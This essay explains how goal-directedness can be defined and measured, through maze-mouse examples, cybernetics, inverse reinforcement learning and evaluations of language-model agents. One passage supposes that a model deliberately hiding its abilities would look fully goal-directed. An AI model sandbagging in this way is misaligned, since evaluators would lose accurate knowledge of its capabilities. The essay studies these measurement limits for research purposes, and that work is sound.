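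Three other tasks follow the same plan. In one, the model receives the heights and has to divide the blocks into two towers so that the lower one is as high as possible, which requires thought but no measuring. In another, the model also has to build the towers, while the program replaces 20% of its commands with random ones and interrupts it with passages from Wikipedia. The last task combines all of this with unknown heights.

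Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times with each number of blocks from three to five. Much stronger models have since replaced all eight. Most of the models didn't make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but even they seemed to fall slightly short on the tasks that required measuring, although the margin of error was too large to be certain.

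The shortfall was often obvious. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them several times, but didn't, and built poor towers. But in another run, with four blocks, it measured the two most promising ones four times each and built the tallest possible tower.

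The results also show that the score differs from plain success. No model did the full task, building with interruptions, perfectly. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet still scored very high because they built as well in the full task as when they only had to build. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect when they only had to build, but did no better than the others in the full task, so they scored lower. A definition based on gain over random actions would not have captured this difference.

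On the two-block tower task, telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, the model fell far short of what its measuring skill allowed. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something about the model as well as the task.

The results might not reflect a lack of effort, since long conversations can also make language models perform worse. Everitt and colleagues checked this with the Gemini models by leading them through the parts of a task one after another in a single long conversation. The models generally did better than when they had to organise the same work themselves, so length wasn't the whole explanation. A failure to see how the parts fit together also seems unlikely to explain the results, because the models'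 written reasoning nearly always showed the right approach, although on three of the tasks some models needed a hint that their first arrangement of the blocks might not be the best.

A model may also hold back in the separate tests, which is harder to rule out. If a mouse with an 85% nose is equally careless in the test of its nose and in the maze, it will score 80% in both, and an observer will conclude that it does everything it can. Everitt and colleagues have to assume that small tasks demand less goal-directedness than large ones. They argue that the drop in performance on the larger tasks supports this, and it does for the models that showed a drop. For a model that scores close to 1, the same data fit full effort and consistent carelessness equally well. A model that deliberately hid its abilities would also look fully goal-directed.

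A low score is also ambiguous. Everitt and colleagues measure directedness only towards the goal in the prompt, but developers may also have trained the models to give short answers and finish promptly. A model that measures each block once may be only weakly directed towards building a tall tower, or it may be pursuing both a tall tower and a short conversation. Animals make the same kind of trade-off when they save energy.

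The ratio also doesn't measure the size of the effect. A mouse that always follows its nose, which is right 51% of the time, scores a perfect 1 for a gain of only 0.01. The gain over a suitable baseline matters more to someone worried about what an AI agent will do to their files this week, because an incapable agent that tries its best may do little. The ratio matters more to someone who wants to know how a more capable successor with similar habits would behave.

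In 2026, Arghal and colleagues tried to separate ability from goals by making the task simple. They let their model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, see the whole grid at every step. In partly hidden grids, language models, including leading ones, did badly and doubled back for no reason, and nobody could tell whether they lacked the ability or the goal. Difficulty still mattered a lot when everything was visible. All of the model's moves were the best available in grids without inner walls, but only 66.6% were in mazes. A maze of this kind has just one best move from each square, so random moves would be right 25% of the time. The model achieved only about 55% of the possible gain over random in mazes, compared with 100% in open grids. The instruction was the same in both, so the walls probably made the goal harder to reach rather than making the model pursue it less. Rotating or mirroring a grid,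 which leaves its difficulty unchanged, made no significant difference to the model's performance.

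## What may count as a goal, and why almost any behaviour fits one

In the examples so far, someone proposed a sensible goal to test for, such as cheese or a tall tower, and the difficulty was finding a fair comparison. But the G in the formula can be any set of outcomes. Unless something limits the choice of G, every system has goals and achieves some of them perfectly.

### The triviality argument

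Suppose the mouse's ten choices were left, right, right, left, left, right, left, right, right, left. A utility function can give 1 to this sequence and 0 to the other 1,023 possible sequences of ten moves. The mouse got 1, the highest possible score, so it maximised this function. It missed the cheese twice, but the function doesn't take cheese into account. The same method works for a mouse that chooses by tossing a coin, and for a stone, which stays put at every step. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes the general point that, whatever a system's history, some utility function ranks that history above all others.

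The AI researcher Rohin Shah used this argument against one line of reasoning for expecting advanced AI to pursue goals. The reasoning starts from results such as the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. As Levine explains it, anyone whose preferences between gambles meet four conditions chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. One condition rules out circular preferences. Suppose a mouse will give up a crumb to swap cheese for a nut, another to swap the nut for a seed, and a third to swap the seed for cheese. It ends up with the cheese it started with and three fewer crumbs. A very capable AI system presumably wouldn't let anyone exploit it like this, so it would maximise some utility function. The final step is to infer that it would therefore pursue a goal.

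*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises Shah as arguing that any behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising a utility function doesn't imply being goal-directed. Even the mouse that trades in a circle maximises a utility function if the function ranks whole histories and puts the one with the pointless round trip at the top. The comment accepts Shah's argument as technically sound, but holds that it misses an important connection between coherent preferences and goals.

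If we denied the second premise and said that everything has goals, including the stone, then "the system was trying to do something" would be true of every system at every moment, and we would learn nothing from it.

The comparative definition gives only partial protection. A coin-tosser would produce the mouse's exact sequence once in 1,024 attempts. If an observer concludes from the record that the mouse's policy always produces this sequence, the difference is 0.999, so the mouse passes almost any threshold. Running the mouse again would expose the mistake. If a coin toss decides where the cheese is and the mouse goes towards it with probability 0.8, the mouse is no more likely than the coin-tosser to repeat the sequence, so the difference is zero.

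A trivial goal can be built from a policy as well as from a record of behaviour. If a mouse always follows its nose and gets a point whenever it makes the move its policy prescribes, it scores ten out of ten on every rerun, while a mouse that chooses by coin toss averages five. This goal therefore passes the test as reliably as the goal of getting cheese.

Nobody thinks the mouse was aiming at that sequence of lefts and rights. *Defining optimization* calls such cases "trivial optimization targets" and doesn't consider them a serious challenge, but says a good definition should deal with them. The hard part is finding a rule that excludes them but still counts the cheese as a goal.

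### Restricting the goals

The most direct remedy is to exclude the system's own actions from the goal. "Left, right, right" and so on then doesn't qualify, because it mentions only the mouse's moves. But the mouse leaves footprints on each square it visits, so an observer can redescribe the whole sequence as a series of footprints, which are part of the environment. Whether the restriction works depends on where the observer draws the line between what a system does and what happens as a result. A strict line would also exclude some good goals. If a user asks a language model for a poem that rhymes, the poem consists entirely of the model's output. People also have goals about their own actions, such as never telling a lie.

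One could instead allow only goals about the state of the world, regardless of how it came about. This can rule out some behaviour, but what it rules out depends on what the observer includes in a state. Suppose a mouse can stay on either of two squares for as long as it likes, but keeps walking from one to the other. If its utility at each moment depends only on which square it is on, walking back and forth can maximise its utility only if it values both squares equally. Otherwise, it should stay on the one it values more. A night watchman also walks back and forth between two doors, and he clearly has a goal. What matters to him is how long ago he checked each door, so his behaviour makes sense once the state includes that. Including the time since the mouse last visited each square would give the mouse a goal too.

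Trivial goals about outcomes also fit the definition, since an observer can always claim that a system aimed at exactly what happened. The mouse ended up with eight pieces of cheese, so an observer could say its goal was to get exactly eight. A mouse that succeeds with probability 0.8 gets exactly eight pieces 30% of the time, against 4% for a coin-tosser, so with a threshold of 0.2, it had the goal of getting eight pieces and leaving two. The goal of getting at least eight scores better, with 68% against 5%, but the definition doesn't exclude a goal because another scores higher. An observer who tries many candidate goals on one record will also find some that fit by luck.

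A penalty for complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest description, handles some of these cases. A list of moves takes one bit per move. If we know where the cheese was and that the mouse succeeds four times out of five, we only have to record where it missed, which takes about 0.72 bits per move on average. This saves 0.28 bits per move, but we also have to describe the goal. If "goes for cheese" takes 50 bits to spell out, it gives the shorter account only after about 180 choices, so for a record of ten choices the plain list is shorter. The result also depends on the language used. In a language with a short word for the mouse's exact sequence and no word for cheese, the sequence would remain the shorter account for many more choices. The observer therefore has to choose the language, and also how much a longer description should count against a goal. The penalty also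 doesn't exclude short descriptions such as "always go right", which seem to describe a habit instead of a goal.

I find it natural to ask of a goal that it predict behaviour nobody has seen yet.

The sequence of ten moves fails this test because it doesn't help an observer predict the eleventh. "Make the moves that the policy prescribes" helps only an observer who already knows the policy, so stating the goal adds nothing. "Get cheese" can be more useful. If a barrier blocks a mouse's usual route, an observer who knows only that the mouse is after cheese can predict that it will look for a way round.

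This is the most useful of the four restrictions, and it excludes most trivial goals when combined with a preference for short descriptions. But the observer must still choose which new situations count. If the observer counts only levels with the coin at the right-hand end, "get the coin" passes the test for the *CoinRun* program. Yet it is reasonable to exclude some situations, since a mouse that fails to find cheese underwater can still want cheese.

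### Goals and defects of planning

The four restrictions rule out the list of moves as a goal and allow "get cheese", but they also allow "avoid cheese", because a mouse that dislikes cheese will still run towards it if the mouse is bad enough at getting what it wants.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that any behaviour is compatible with any goal. The paper splits an agent into a reward function, which represents what the agent wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's rationality and biases. An observer sees only the policy that the two produce together. The paper assumes that the observer knows the complete policy, including what the agent would do in situations that never arise. Even so, for every policy and every reward function, some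 planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the same policy.

In a less artificial example, two mice choose between cheese and an empty square. Both value the empty square at 0. The first values cheese at 1 and picks the option with the higher value, while the second values cheese at −1 and picks the lower, so both run to the cheese. If each follows its rule only four times out of five, the probability of the ten-choice record is the same for both, about 0.0067, and even ten thousand choices would not let an observer tell them apart.

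Changing the environment doesn't help distinguish the two mice. If an owl sits beside the cheese and the first mouse values the owl at −5, that side is now worth −4, so the mouse prefers the empty square. The second mouse values the owl at 5, so that side is worth 4, and it picks the empty square because 0 is lower. The two minus signs cancel in every situation, so the mice always make the same choice. The mouse whose nose usually points the wrong way is different, because an experimenter can test its nose.

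Occam's razor, the usual preference for the simpler of two rival explanations, does not help here, because "likes cheese and picks the best option" is no simpler than "dislikes cheese and picks the worst". Armstrong and Mindermann show that the same holds in general. They measure the complexity of a pair of planner and reward function by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and turning a pair into its opposite takes only a few extra instructions in any reasonable programming language.

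Choosing the simplest explanation may even lead to a bad answer. Anyone who has the planner and the reward function can work out the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The pair "follows this policy and wants nothing" is hardly more complex than the policy, so it is among the simplest. A pair that people would find reasonable has to contain more, such as which human choices are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann mention, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A full account of a shopper would have to include how strong this bias is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that such an account is probably far from the simplest, but they state this as a conjecture. They also considered complexity measures that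 count running time, and found that these don't solve the problem.

One reply is that the argument proves too much. We could also split the universe's history into laws and initial conditions in silly ways, such as putting everything that ever happens into the initial conditions and having laws that do nothing. Few people conclude from this that simplicity is useless in physics. The conjecture could also be false, since the real planner and reward function might be the simplest way to generate a person's behaviour. This is a fair objection to the claim that simplicity favours "wants nothing", but it is weaker against the opposite pair, which is about as simple as the real one whatever the real one is.

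A more practical reply is that creatures that reliably choose what they like least don't exist. Evolution would have removed them, and nobody would train an AI system that way on purpose. That seems right, but it is an assumption about planners, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we need one. They call such assumptions "normative" and argue that people must share many of them, because people often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational. The comparative definition includes such an assumption. Under it, a system's goals are the outcomes that its actions further, so a mouse that reliably gets cheese never counts as trying to avoid cheese and failing. But the definition also gives the wrong goals for systems that really do fail, such as the pizza drone with the faulty map.

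Both descriptions give the same prediction for every move the mouse makes, but someone who wants to help the mouse needs to know which one is right to decide whether to bring cheese or take it away.

Mistaken beliefs are often easier to distinguish from goals than planning defects are. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards could beat her hand, but Bob has been playing with great confidence. Alice calls, so the better hand wins the money. Perhaps she wants the money and trusts the odds. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, wants to flatter him by letting him win, and takes his confidence to mean that he has the better hand. If she saw that Bob's cards were weak, she would call in the first case and fold in the second. But this experiment works only if we assume that she believes what she sees and acts sensibly on what she wants.

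### Cheese, this cheese, food or an end to hunger

Even if we take for granted that the mouse is competent, several descriptions of its goal may fit. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether it wants this particular piece of cheese or any cheese, and whether the real goal might be to stave off hunger. These descriptions differ in granularity, meaning how finely they specify the goal. In the ordinary maze they all predict the same behaviour, but simple experiments can separate them:

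| Two descriptions | Experiment | If the first is right | If the second is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| This piece of cheese, or any cheese | Put the original piece on one side and a fresh one on the other | The mouse goes to the original | It goes to either side equally often |
| Cheese, or any food | Put a nut on one side and nothing on the other | It goes to either side equally often | It goes to the nut |
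| Eating, or an end to hunger | Feed the mouse through a tube first, then offer cheese | It still goes to the cheese | It loses interest |

If the mouse goes to cheese 80% of the time and to a nut 65% of the time, "food, preferably cheese" describes its goal better than either of the candidates. A utility function can express this goal by assigning a nut a value between those of nothing and cheese. A mouse that ignores the nut may not know that nuts are food. Højmark and colleagues' experiment with invented documents, described earlier, had the same structure as the experiments in the table.

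Rajcic and Søgaard put the general problem in terms of propositions. One goal is a list of things that must be true, and the other is the same list with one more item. Whether an experiment can separate the two depends on the item. "Cheese in a quiet place" is easy to test with a noisy maze. "Cheese for the first ten thousand choices, and nuts after that" is testable too, but only by someone who watches for longer than ten thousand choices. For any finite experiment there is a version of this goal that switches just after the experiment ends. No series of observations excludes all of these versions, and we rightly ignore them because they are needlessly complicated. (Eating the cheese now and storing it for winter are also different goals, but how far ahead a goal reaches is a separate problem.)

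Other additions to a goal make no difference in any experiment. Suppose we say the mouse's goal is that it gets the cheese and the sun rises tomorrow. The sun will rise whatever the mouse does, so the difference from random choice is still 0.3, and the mouse has this goal if it has the goal of getting cheese. The comparative definition excludes the sunrise as a goal by itself, but allows it as an addition to something the mouse does affect. We could require the system's actions to influence every part of a goal, but then the observer has to decide how to divide a goal into parts.

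### What behaviour can reveal under strong assumptions

An observer may still be able to learn something about goals from behaviour. Amin and Singh (2016) studied an observer who can choose the agent's environments in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that the agent always acts optimally, that its reward depends only on which state it is in, and that the observer sees its full policy in each environment.

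They first set aside differences in the scale of the rewards, which don't affect behaviour. They also make an exception for an agent that gets the same reward everywhere. Such an agent may do anything, so no behaviour can rule out a constant reward.

The remaining ambiguity comes from the environment, and the observer can remove it by choosing other environments. Amin and Singh give the example of an agent that always takes the shortest path to a square x. It might value only x, or it might also value another square, y, on one of the shortest paths. Moving the walls shows that it does value y. Another maze shows how much it values y, because the agent goes there instead of to x when y is at most four steps away and x is at least eleven.

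If the observer can rearrange the environment completely, a short procedure recovers the whole reward function. The observer first runs a knockout tournament, giving the agent a choice between staying on one square and staying on another, for many pairs of squares at once, and keeping the winners until only the best square is left. A similar tournament finds the worst. For each remaining square, the agent then chooses between staying there for good and taking a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst square. If it is indifferent when the chance of the worst square is 30%, the square is worth 0.7 on a scale from 0 (the worst square) to 1 (the best). The observer finds the point of indifference by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. With a hundred squares and a precision of 0.01, the two tournaments take seven environments each and the gambles another seven, or 21 in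 total.

Few observers have this much control. In a simulation by Amin and Singh, the experimenter could only build walls in a ten-by-ten grid, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. The best method that relied on a single maze still misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5. According to *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the ambiguity also remains when a person actively helps a machine learn their reward function, if the two work on only one task.

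The procedure also assumes that the agent acts optimally. If we apply it to the mouse that always picks the worst option, it gives a precise but reversed answer, assigning 0.3 to a square worth 0.7. Using more environments would make this answer more precise without correcting it.

Amin and Singh's observer also knows how each environment works and assumes the agent knows it too. Levine describes a theorem for the opposite case, in which the observer knows the utility function and wants to find out what the agent believes. For example, if a hidden condition determines which of two treatments works, the observer can vary the probability of this condition and note when the agent switches treatments. This shows how effective the agent believes each treatment is. But nobody can recover both the goal and the beliefs from behaviour without further assumptions. A mouse that goes left may want cheese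 and believe the cheese is on the left, or dislike cheese and believe it is on the right.

Knowing a system's goal may not be enough to predict what it will do next, either. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI system that chooses between two treatments, A and B.

The system knows that treatment A works for 40% of the patients it has seen and treatment B for 60%. It aims to cure as many patients as possible, and the observer knows this. Now the system has to treat patients who also take a second drug, which changes their blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues construct two sets of beliefs that fit all the earlier data equally well. Under the first, B will cure 80% of the new patients and A 20%. Under the second, A will cure 80% and B 40%. An observer who has seen only the earlier behaviour can't tell which treatment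 the system will choose.

Past behaviour still narrows the possibilities. In this example, it limits the advantage that the system expects from B to between −0.4 and 0.8, out of a possible −1 to 1. The range is narrower when the new situation is more familiar. Only 40% of the earlier patients had the blood pressure that the second drug produces, so the range is 1.2 wide. If 90% had had it, the range would be 0.2 wide. Observing the system in several environments also narrows the range. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the system learns only that something about the patients' blood pressure has changed, and not how, its earlier behaviour rules out neither treatment.

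These limits all assume that the observer has identified the goal correctly. Bellot and colleagues also consider a system that pursues a stand-in for health, such as its own estimate of the disease's progress. If the stand-in indicates health in at least 90% of the cases where the patient is healthy, the guaranteed range widens to between −0.64 and 0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the stand-in relates to health, the range is again −1 to 1, and no amount of observation can show which treatment the system will choose.

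## The time interval and persistence within it

A photograph of a mouse in mid-stride doesn't show whether the mouse is after the cheese in the corner. We can't tell by applying the comparative definition to the photograph either, because that definition compares the outcome of the mouse's policy with the outcomes other policies would have had, and at a single instant no policy has had an outcome yet.

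People say that a mouse is trying to get cheese at noon, much as they say that a car is doing 50 kilometres an hour at noon. Both statements depend on a stretch of time around noon. The car's speed settles on a value as we take shorter and shorter stretches, but this method doesn't work for the mouse. In a hundredth of a second, the mouse can't reach the cheese whatever it does, so the difference from random behaviour is zero, as it is for every shorter stretch. An observer has to use an interval long enough for the mouse's choices to matter, and the formula doesn't fix how long that is.

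The formula also ignores how a system reaches the result. A chess program that plays a memorised list of moves passes the test if the opponent always makes the replies that the list's writer expected, and so does a program that looks at the board. If the opponent tries something new, the first program carries on with its list, while the second changes its plan. In the 1940s and 1950s, several scientists and philosophers tried to define goals by whether a system corrects its course in this way.

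### Feedback

The best-known early attempt to define purpose came out of war work. Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics* traces it to a device that Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. With Arturo Rosenblueth, they then wrote a short paper on purpose in general, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943). It calls behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", and defines a goal as a final condition in which the system stands in a definite relation, in time or space, to some other object or event.

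They admit that this is vague. Their more exact notion is negative feedback, in which the system's remaining distance from the goal controls its next action so as to reduce that distance. They call such behaviour "teleological", an old word for things that happen for the sake of an end. They write that teleology had a bad name chiefly because people thought it required a cause that comes after its effect. Feedback requires no such cause, because the error at one moment causes the correction at the next.

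Feedback can succeed or fail depending on how strongly it corrects an error. Let e be the angle between a missile's heading and the direction of its target, and let the missile turn by k times e at each step, so that the new error is (1 − k)e. If k is 0.5, an error of 8 degrees shrinks to 4, then 2, then 1. If k is 2.5, every correction overshoots, and 8 degrees becomes −12, then 18, then −27. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine like this, which chases a moving light and swings more and more widely until it misses. They compare it to a patient with damage to the cerebellum who spills a glass of water because the hand swings more and more as it nears the mouth. Under the comparative definition, the machine and the patient would hardly count as having a goal, since neither succeeds. A definition based on feedback seems to capture the sense in which both are trying. But Rosenblueth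 and colleagues require the feedback to be negative, and they say it turns positive when the swings grow, so it isn't clear that their definition covers such cases.

Whether an observer sees feedback can also depend on the interval they consider. Once a snake begins to strike at a frog, it gets no signal from the frog, because the strike is too fast for the snake's nerves. Rosenblueth and colleagues call the strike purposeful but not feedback behaviour. But if the snake spent the previous minute turning to keep the frog in front of it, an observer who includes that minute will see many corrections.

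A thermostat with its boiler and a homing missile both meet the definition. A clock doesn't, because it runs in an orderly way without moving towards any final condition. A ball in a bowl is harder to exclude, because the slope pushes it back more strongly the further it is from the bottom, so its error does control its movement. It fails only because Rosenblueth and colleagues also require the behaviour to be active, meaning that the system supplies the energy, and the ball got its energy from whoever lifted it. This requirement may also exclude behaviour that has a goal, since their own example of passive behaviour is a soaring bird, which may well be looking for prey.

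### Directive correlation

Gerd Sommerhoff's book *Analytical Biology* (1950) defines "directive correlation" using three successive times, t₀, t₁ and t₂. At t₁ the environment is in state E and the system gives response R. The response is directively correlated with the environment, with respect to an outcome G at t₂, if a condition at t₀ affects both E and R in such a way that, had the condition been different within a certain range, both would have been different but would still have matched, and G would still have followed. Mismatched pairs of E and R must not lead to G.

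For example, a house might have a thermostat set to 20 °C and lose 0.2 kilowatts of heat for each degree it is warmer than the air outside. The weather at t₀ affects the heat loss at t₁, an hour later. The house loses 2 kilowatts if it is 10 °C outside and 4 kilowatts if it is 0 °C. The thermostat makes the boiler supply 2 kilowatts in the first case and 4 in the second, and the room is at 20 °C at t₂. If we swapped the two responses, the room would end up too warm in the first case and too cold in the second. If we set t₁ only one minute after the weather changes, the boiler may not have reacted yet, in which case its output does not correlate with the heat loss. The thermostat can therefore have the goal over hours but not over minutes.

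A homing missile passes in the same way. The target turns at t₀, the missile matches the target's new course at t₁, and they collide at t₂. Unfortunately, the ball seems to pass as well. It rolls right if someone releases it on the left and left if someone releases it on the right, and it ends up at the bottom either way.

### Plasticity and persistence

The philosophers R. B. Braithwaite, in 1953, and Ernest Nagel, in 1977, built their accounts on flexible behaviour. The marine biologist E. S. Russell, in *Goal-Directed Activity in Life* (1945), had already studied the marks of goal-directed activity in organisms. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, states the two central criteria exactly:

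- A system is *plastic* with respect to an outcome if it achieves the outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths.
- A system is *persistent* with respect to an outcome if, for any disturbance within a certain range, it makes compensating changes that keep it on a path to the outcome. A disturbance is something that would have prevented the outcome without those changes.

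Neither definition uses the word "goal", so neither is circular, but the ball satisfies both. According to Okasha's *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022), Nagel therefore borrowed a further requirement from Sommerhoff, called orthogonality, to exclude processes that simply follow from a physical law. Okasha calls this requirement somewhat obscure, but roughly it means that the disturbance and the compensation must be able to vary independently.

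| | Thermostat and boiler | Homing missile | Ball in a bowl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plasticity | Warms the room from many starting temperatures | Hits the target from many launch points | Reaches the bottom from anywhere on the side |
| Persistence | Heats for longer if someone opens a window | Turns when the target turns | Rolls back after a push |
| Orthogonality | A room can be cold while the boiler is off | A missile can fly straight on while the target turns | The slope always pushes a displaced ball back |

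Orthogonality classifies systems in the usual way, but it isn't obvious that it marks a real difference. In a working thermostat, a cold room switches on the boiler as reliably as the side of a bowl pushes back a ball. The room temperature and the boiler can vary independently only if we imagine cutting a wire, but we could also imagine flattening the bowl. An observer who allows only the first change has decided to treat the wiring as adjustable and the shape of the bowl as fixed. *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* raises a similar doubt. It recalls that people before Newton thought of falling bodies as goal-directed, and leaves open whether the modern distinction always has an objective basis.

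Persistence also doesn't show that a system plans. Okasha describes *Portia* spiders, which make long detours to reach their prey and lose sight of it on the way. Experiments showed that they decide where to turn by whether they see horizontal lines, which is much simpler than surveying the ground and choosing a route, as they appear to do. On the behavioural definitions, the spider still has the goal of reaching its prey.

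### Goals that are not there

All of these definitions have trouble with goals whose object is missing. The philosopher Richard Taylor raised the problem against Rosenblueth and colleagues in 1950, and Israel Scheffler developed it in 1959. A missile gets signals from its target, but a person searching the house for keys left at work gets no signals from the keys. Okasha's example is a salmon returning to its home stream, which has dried up. The salmon can't end up in any relation to the stream, and no signal from the stream can correct the salmon's course.

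Tugby discusses at length Scheffler's example of a cat that crouches in front of a mousehole from which nothing emerges. Because the cat has caught nothing, an observer can't infer its goal from a successful outcome. Its crouching seems to fit several goals, including some unrelated to mice. If someone put down a bowl of cream, the cat would go for that.

Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950), in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, were unwilling to rely on a machine's designer to identify its missing target. Tugby cites their example of a weapon that turns out, against its designer's intentions, to be organised so as to kill innocent people. The more promising reply is that the cat would have caught a mouse if one had appeared. But this could be false even though the cat was after a mouse, because its owner might have brought out some salmon at that very moment and made it lose interest. One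 can add that the cat must keep the relevant properties, such as its state of mind, from t until some later time t′. That excludes the salmon case, but not the case of a bird of prey that keeps all its properties and misses because strange shadows confuse it. If we exclude every circumstance that would prevent success, we are claiming only that the bird would succeed unless something stopped it, which is true of anything.

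The comparative definition does better than these attempts because it uses probabilities. Suppose crouching at the hole for an hour gives the cat a 10% chance of catching a mouse, while random behaviour gives it 1%. The difference is 9 percentage points whether or not a mouse appears. Crouching doesn't raise the cat's chance of getting cream, so cream isn't its goal during that hour, even though the cat would have accepted some. However, these figures depend on a model in which there may be a mouse in the hole. If the last mouse died yesterday and the observer's model includes this, both chances are zero, and the definition misses the cat's goal, as it did with the mouse in the empty maze.

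### Recovery from a push

A more recent definition centres on recovery from disturbance. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target states from any point in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, and continues to do so despite disturbances. Flint's example is a program that computes the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone overwrites the current guess with, say, 1.8 while the program is running, the next steps bring it back towards 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such a change. A team of builders recovers in the same way if someone takes down a wall overnight. A satellite doesn't, since it stays in its new orbit after a small push.

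On this definition, a ball in a valley is an optimizing system. Flint accepts this, and *Defining optimization* does too, under the heading of "boring" optimization. The difference between the ball and an agent is one of degree. A barrier across the slope stops the ball. A capable robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom would move it over the barrier, so the system that includes the robot recovers from more kinds of disturbance.

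Flint's definition excludes the bottle cap, which caused trouble earlier, without a list of alternatives. The water in a capped bottle starts inside and stays inside, so the target set is no smaller than the basin. If we move a drop outside, it doesn't go back in.

The definition has two drawbacks for attributing goals. It applies to a whole system, such as the ball, valley and robot together, and Flint denies that one can always say which part does the optimizing. Someone who asks what the robot was trying to do wants an answer about the robot. The definition also excludes a program that finds the lowest point of a curve in one step by solving an equation, because the program has no intermediate guess that anyone could overwrite. Yet this program finds the lowest point just as well as one that searches for it.

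Flint also has to account for the fact that no system keeps recovering forever. If we sealed the builders in a room, they would eventually run out of food and energy, and in the very long run the room would contain only gas. Flint suggests either assuming a power source or asking whether the system tends towards its targets "up to time T". *Defining optimization* makes a similar point about systems that spread out over all their possible states if they run for long enough. Optimization in such a system can only be a temporary property of its path.

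### Choosing the interval

The mouse got the cheese on each of the last seven of its ten choices. Over all ten, it beat a coin-tosser by less than a threshold of 0.4 per choice. Over the last seven alone, it beat a coin-tosser by 0.5 per choice, so it had the goal of getting cheese over that shorter interval.

The last seven choices are also strong evidence, but only if the observer named them in advance. In that case, a coin-tosser would have a 1/128 chance of getting all seven right. The chance is higher if the observer can choose the run afterwards. In ten tosses, a run of seven or more hits can begin at the first toss, with a probability of 1/128, or at the second, third or fourth after a miss, each with a probability of 1/256. The total is 5/256, or about one in 51. The chance of such a run rises to nearly one in three in a hundred tosses and about 98% in a thousand. If an observer watches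 for long enough and picks the interval afterwards, even a mouse that chooses at random will almost certainly have a period in which it seems to have been seeking cheese.

Perhaps the mouse did need three choices to learn what the smell meant. The observer got this idea from the record, so testing it independently would require new data, such as seven more choices. It is safer to fix the interval by something other than success, such as the start and end of a game, or the time between a user's request and the agent's final answer.

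The length of the interval matters even when luck plays no part. Over a single move, a chess player who gives up a queen to force checkmate five moves later appears to be trying to lose. Okasha describes scrub jays that put off hiding their food while other birds are watching, so over an interval that covers only the delay, the jays do nothing to hide it. Long intervals can also obscure goals. If a mouse makes 100 choices in a day, goes for cheese with 80% success in ten of them and chooses at random in the rest, its average advantage over the day is only 0.03.

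### Dormant, temporary and distant goals

Suppose a chess player is asleep at 3 a.m. between two rounds of a tournament, and we want to know whether she has the goal of winning during the next hour of sleep. Sleeping through that hour helps her to win more than behaving at random would, because wandering about and switching lights on would leave her tired. But it also helps her to drive safely, to be patient with her children and to do anything else that requires rest, so her behaviour in that hour doesn't distinguish the goal of winning at chess from these other goals.

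The evidence that the sleeping chess player has the goal of winning comes from how she plays before and after the night, and from what she would do if someone woke her and told her that the round had started. "She has the goal of winning" can mean that she is pursuing it during a given interval, or that her policy would lead her to pursue it whenever she gets the chance. The comparative definition is about pursuit, so under it she can have the goal over the weekend without having it during each hour. The same is true of a language-model agent waiting for a reply. It may be computing nothing while it waits, and it will resume from the saved conversation.

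Other goals come to an end. Okasha reports the biologist Ernst Mayr's view that a goal-directed process has an endpoint and stops on reaching it, as when a salmon arrives at its home stream. This view doesn't fit thermostats, which never finish, but it suggests a test for temporary goals. Okasha also describes work by the psychologist Anthony Dickinson in which a rat learns to press a lever for food, and an experimenter then conditions it to dislike the food. A rat that keeps pressing is acting from habit, while one that stops had been pressing to get food it wanted.

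People often drop a goal without reaching it, sometimes after pursuing it only briefly. Okasha takes this as a reason to doubt that persistence is what makes human behaviour purposive. One could answer that a person who gave up after ten minutes had the goal for those ten minutes and would have persisted during them. That seems right, but it needs a safeguard, because if an observer may end the interval at the moment a system gives up, every system meets the persistence criterion.

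An outcome may fall due after the interval in which the system acts. So far, the outcome had to come about by t₁, the end of that interval. A jay that hides food in October and needs it in January would then score zero for "have food in January", because nothing it does can make that happen by the end of October. Goals like this require a second date T in the formula, later than t₁, for the outcome. The observer also has to decide what the jay does between the two dates. A jay that behaved at random until January wouldn't find even well-hidden food, so a fair test of the October hiding lets both the jay and the one it is compared with behave normally from November on. An observer who can't wait until January can test for a nearer outcome, such as food in safe places by November, since a system that pursues a later outcome often also pursues an earlier one that leads to it.

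### Whether language-model agents keep a goal

An AI agent that works on one task for a long time may stop pursuing the goal it received at the start. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* with four language models, each of which managed a simulated investment fund. The goal in the instructions was either to maximise profits or to minimise the emissions of the companies in the portfolio. The model then bought and sold shares each quarter, and each share suited only one of the two goals. The experiment therefore measures how long the model's behaviour continues to fit the goal in its instructions.

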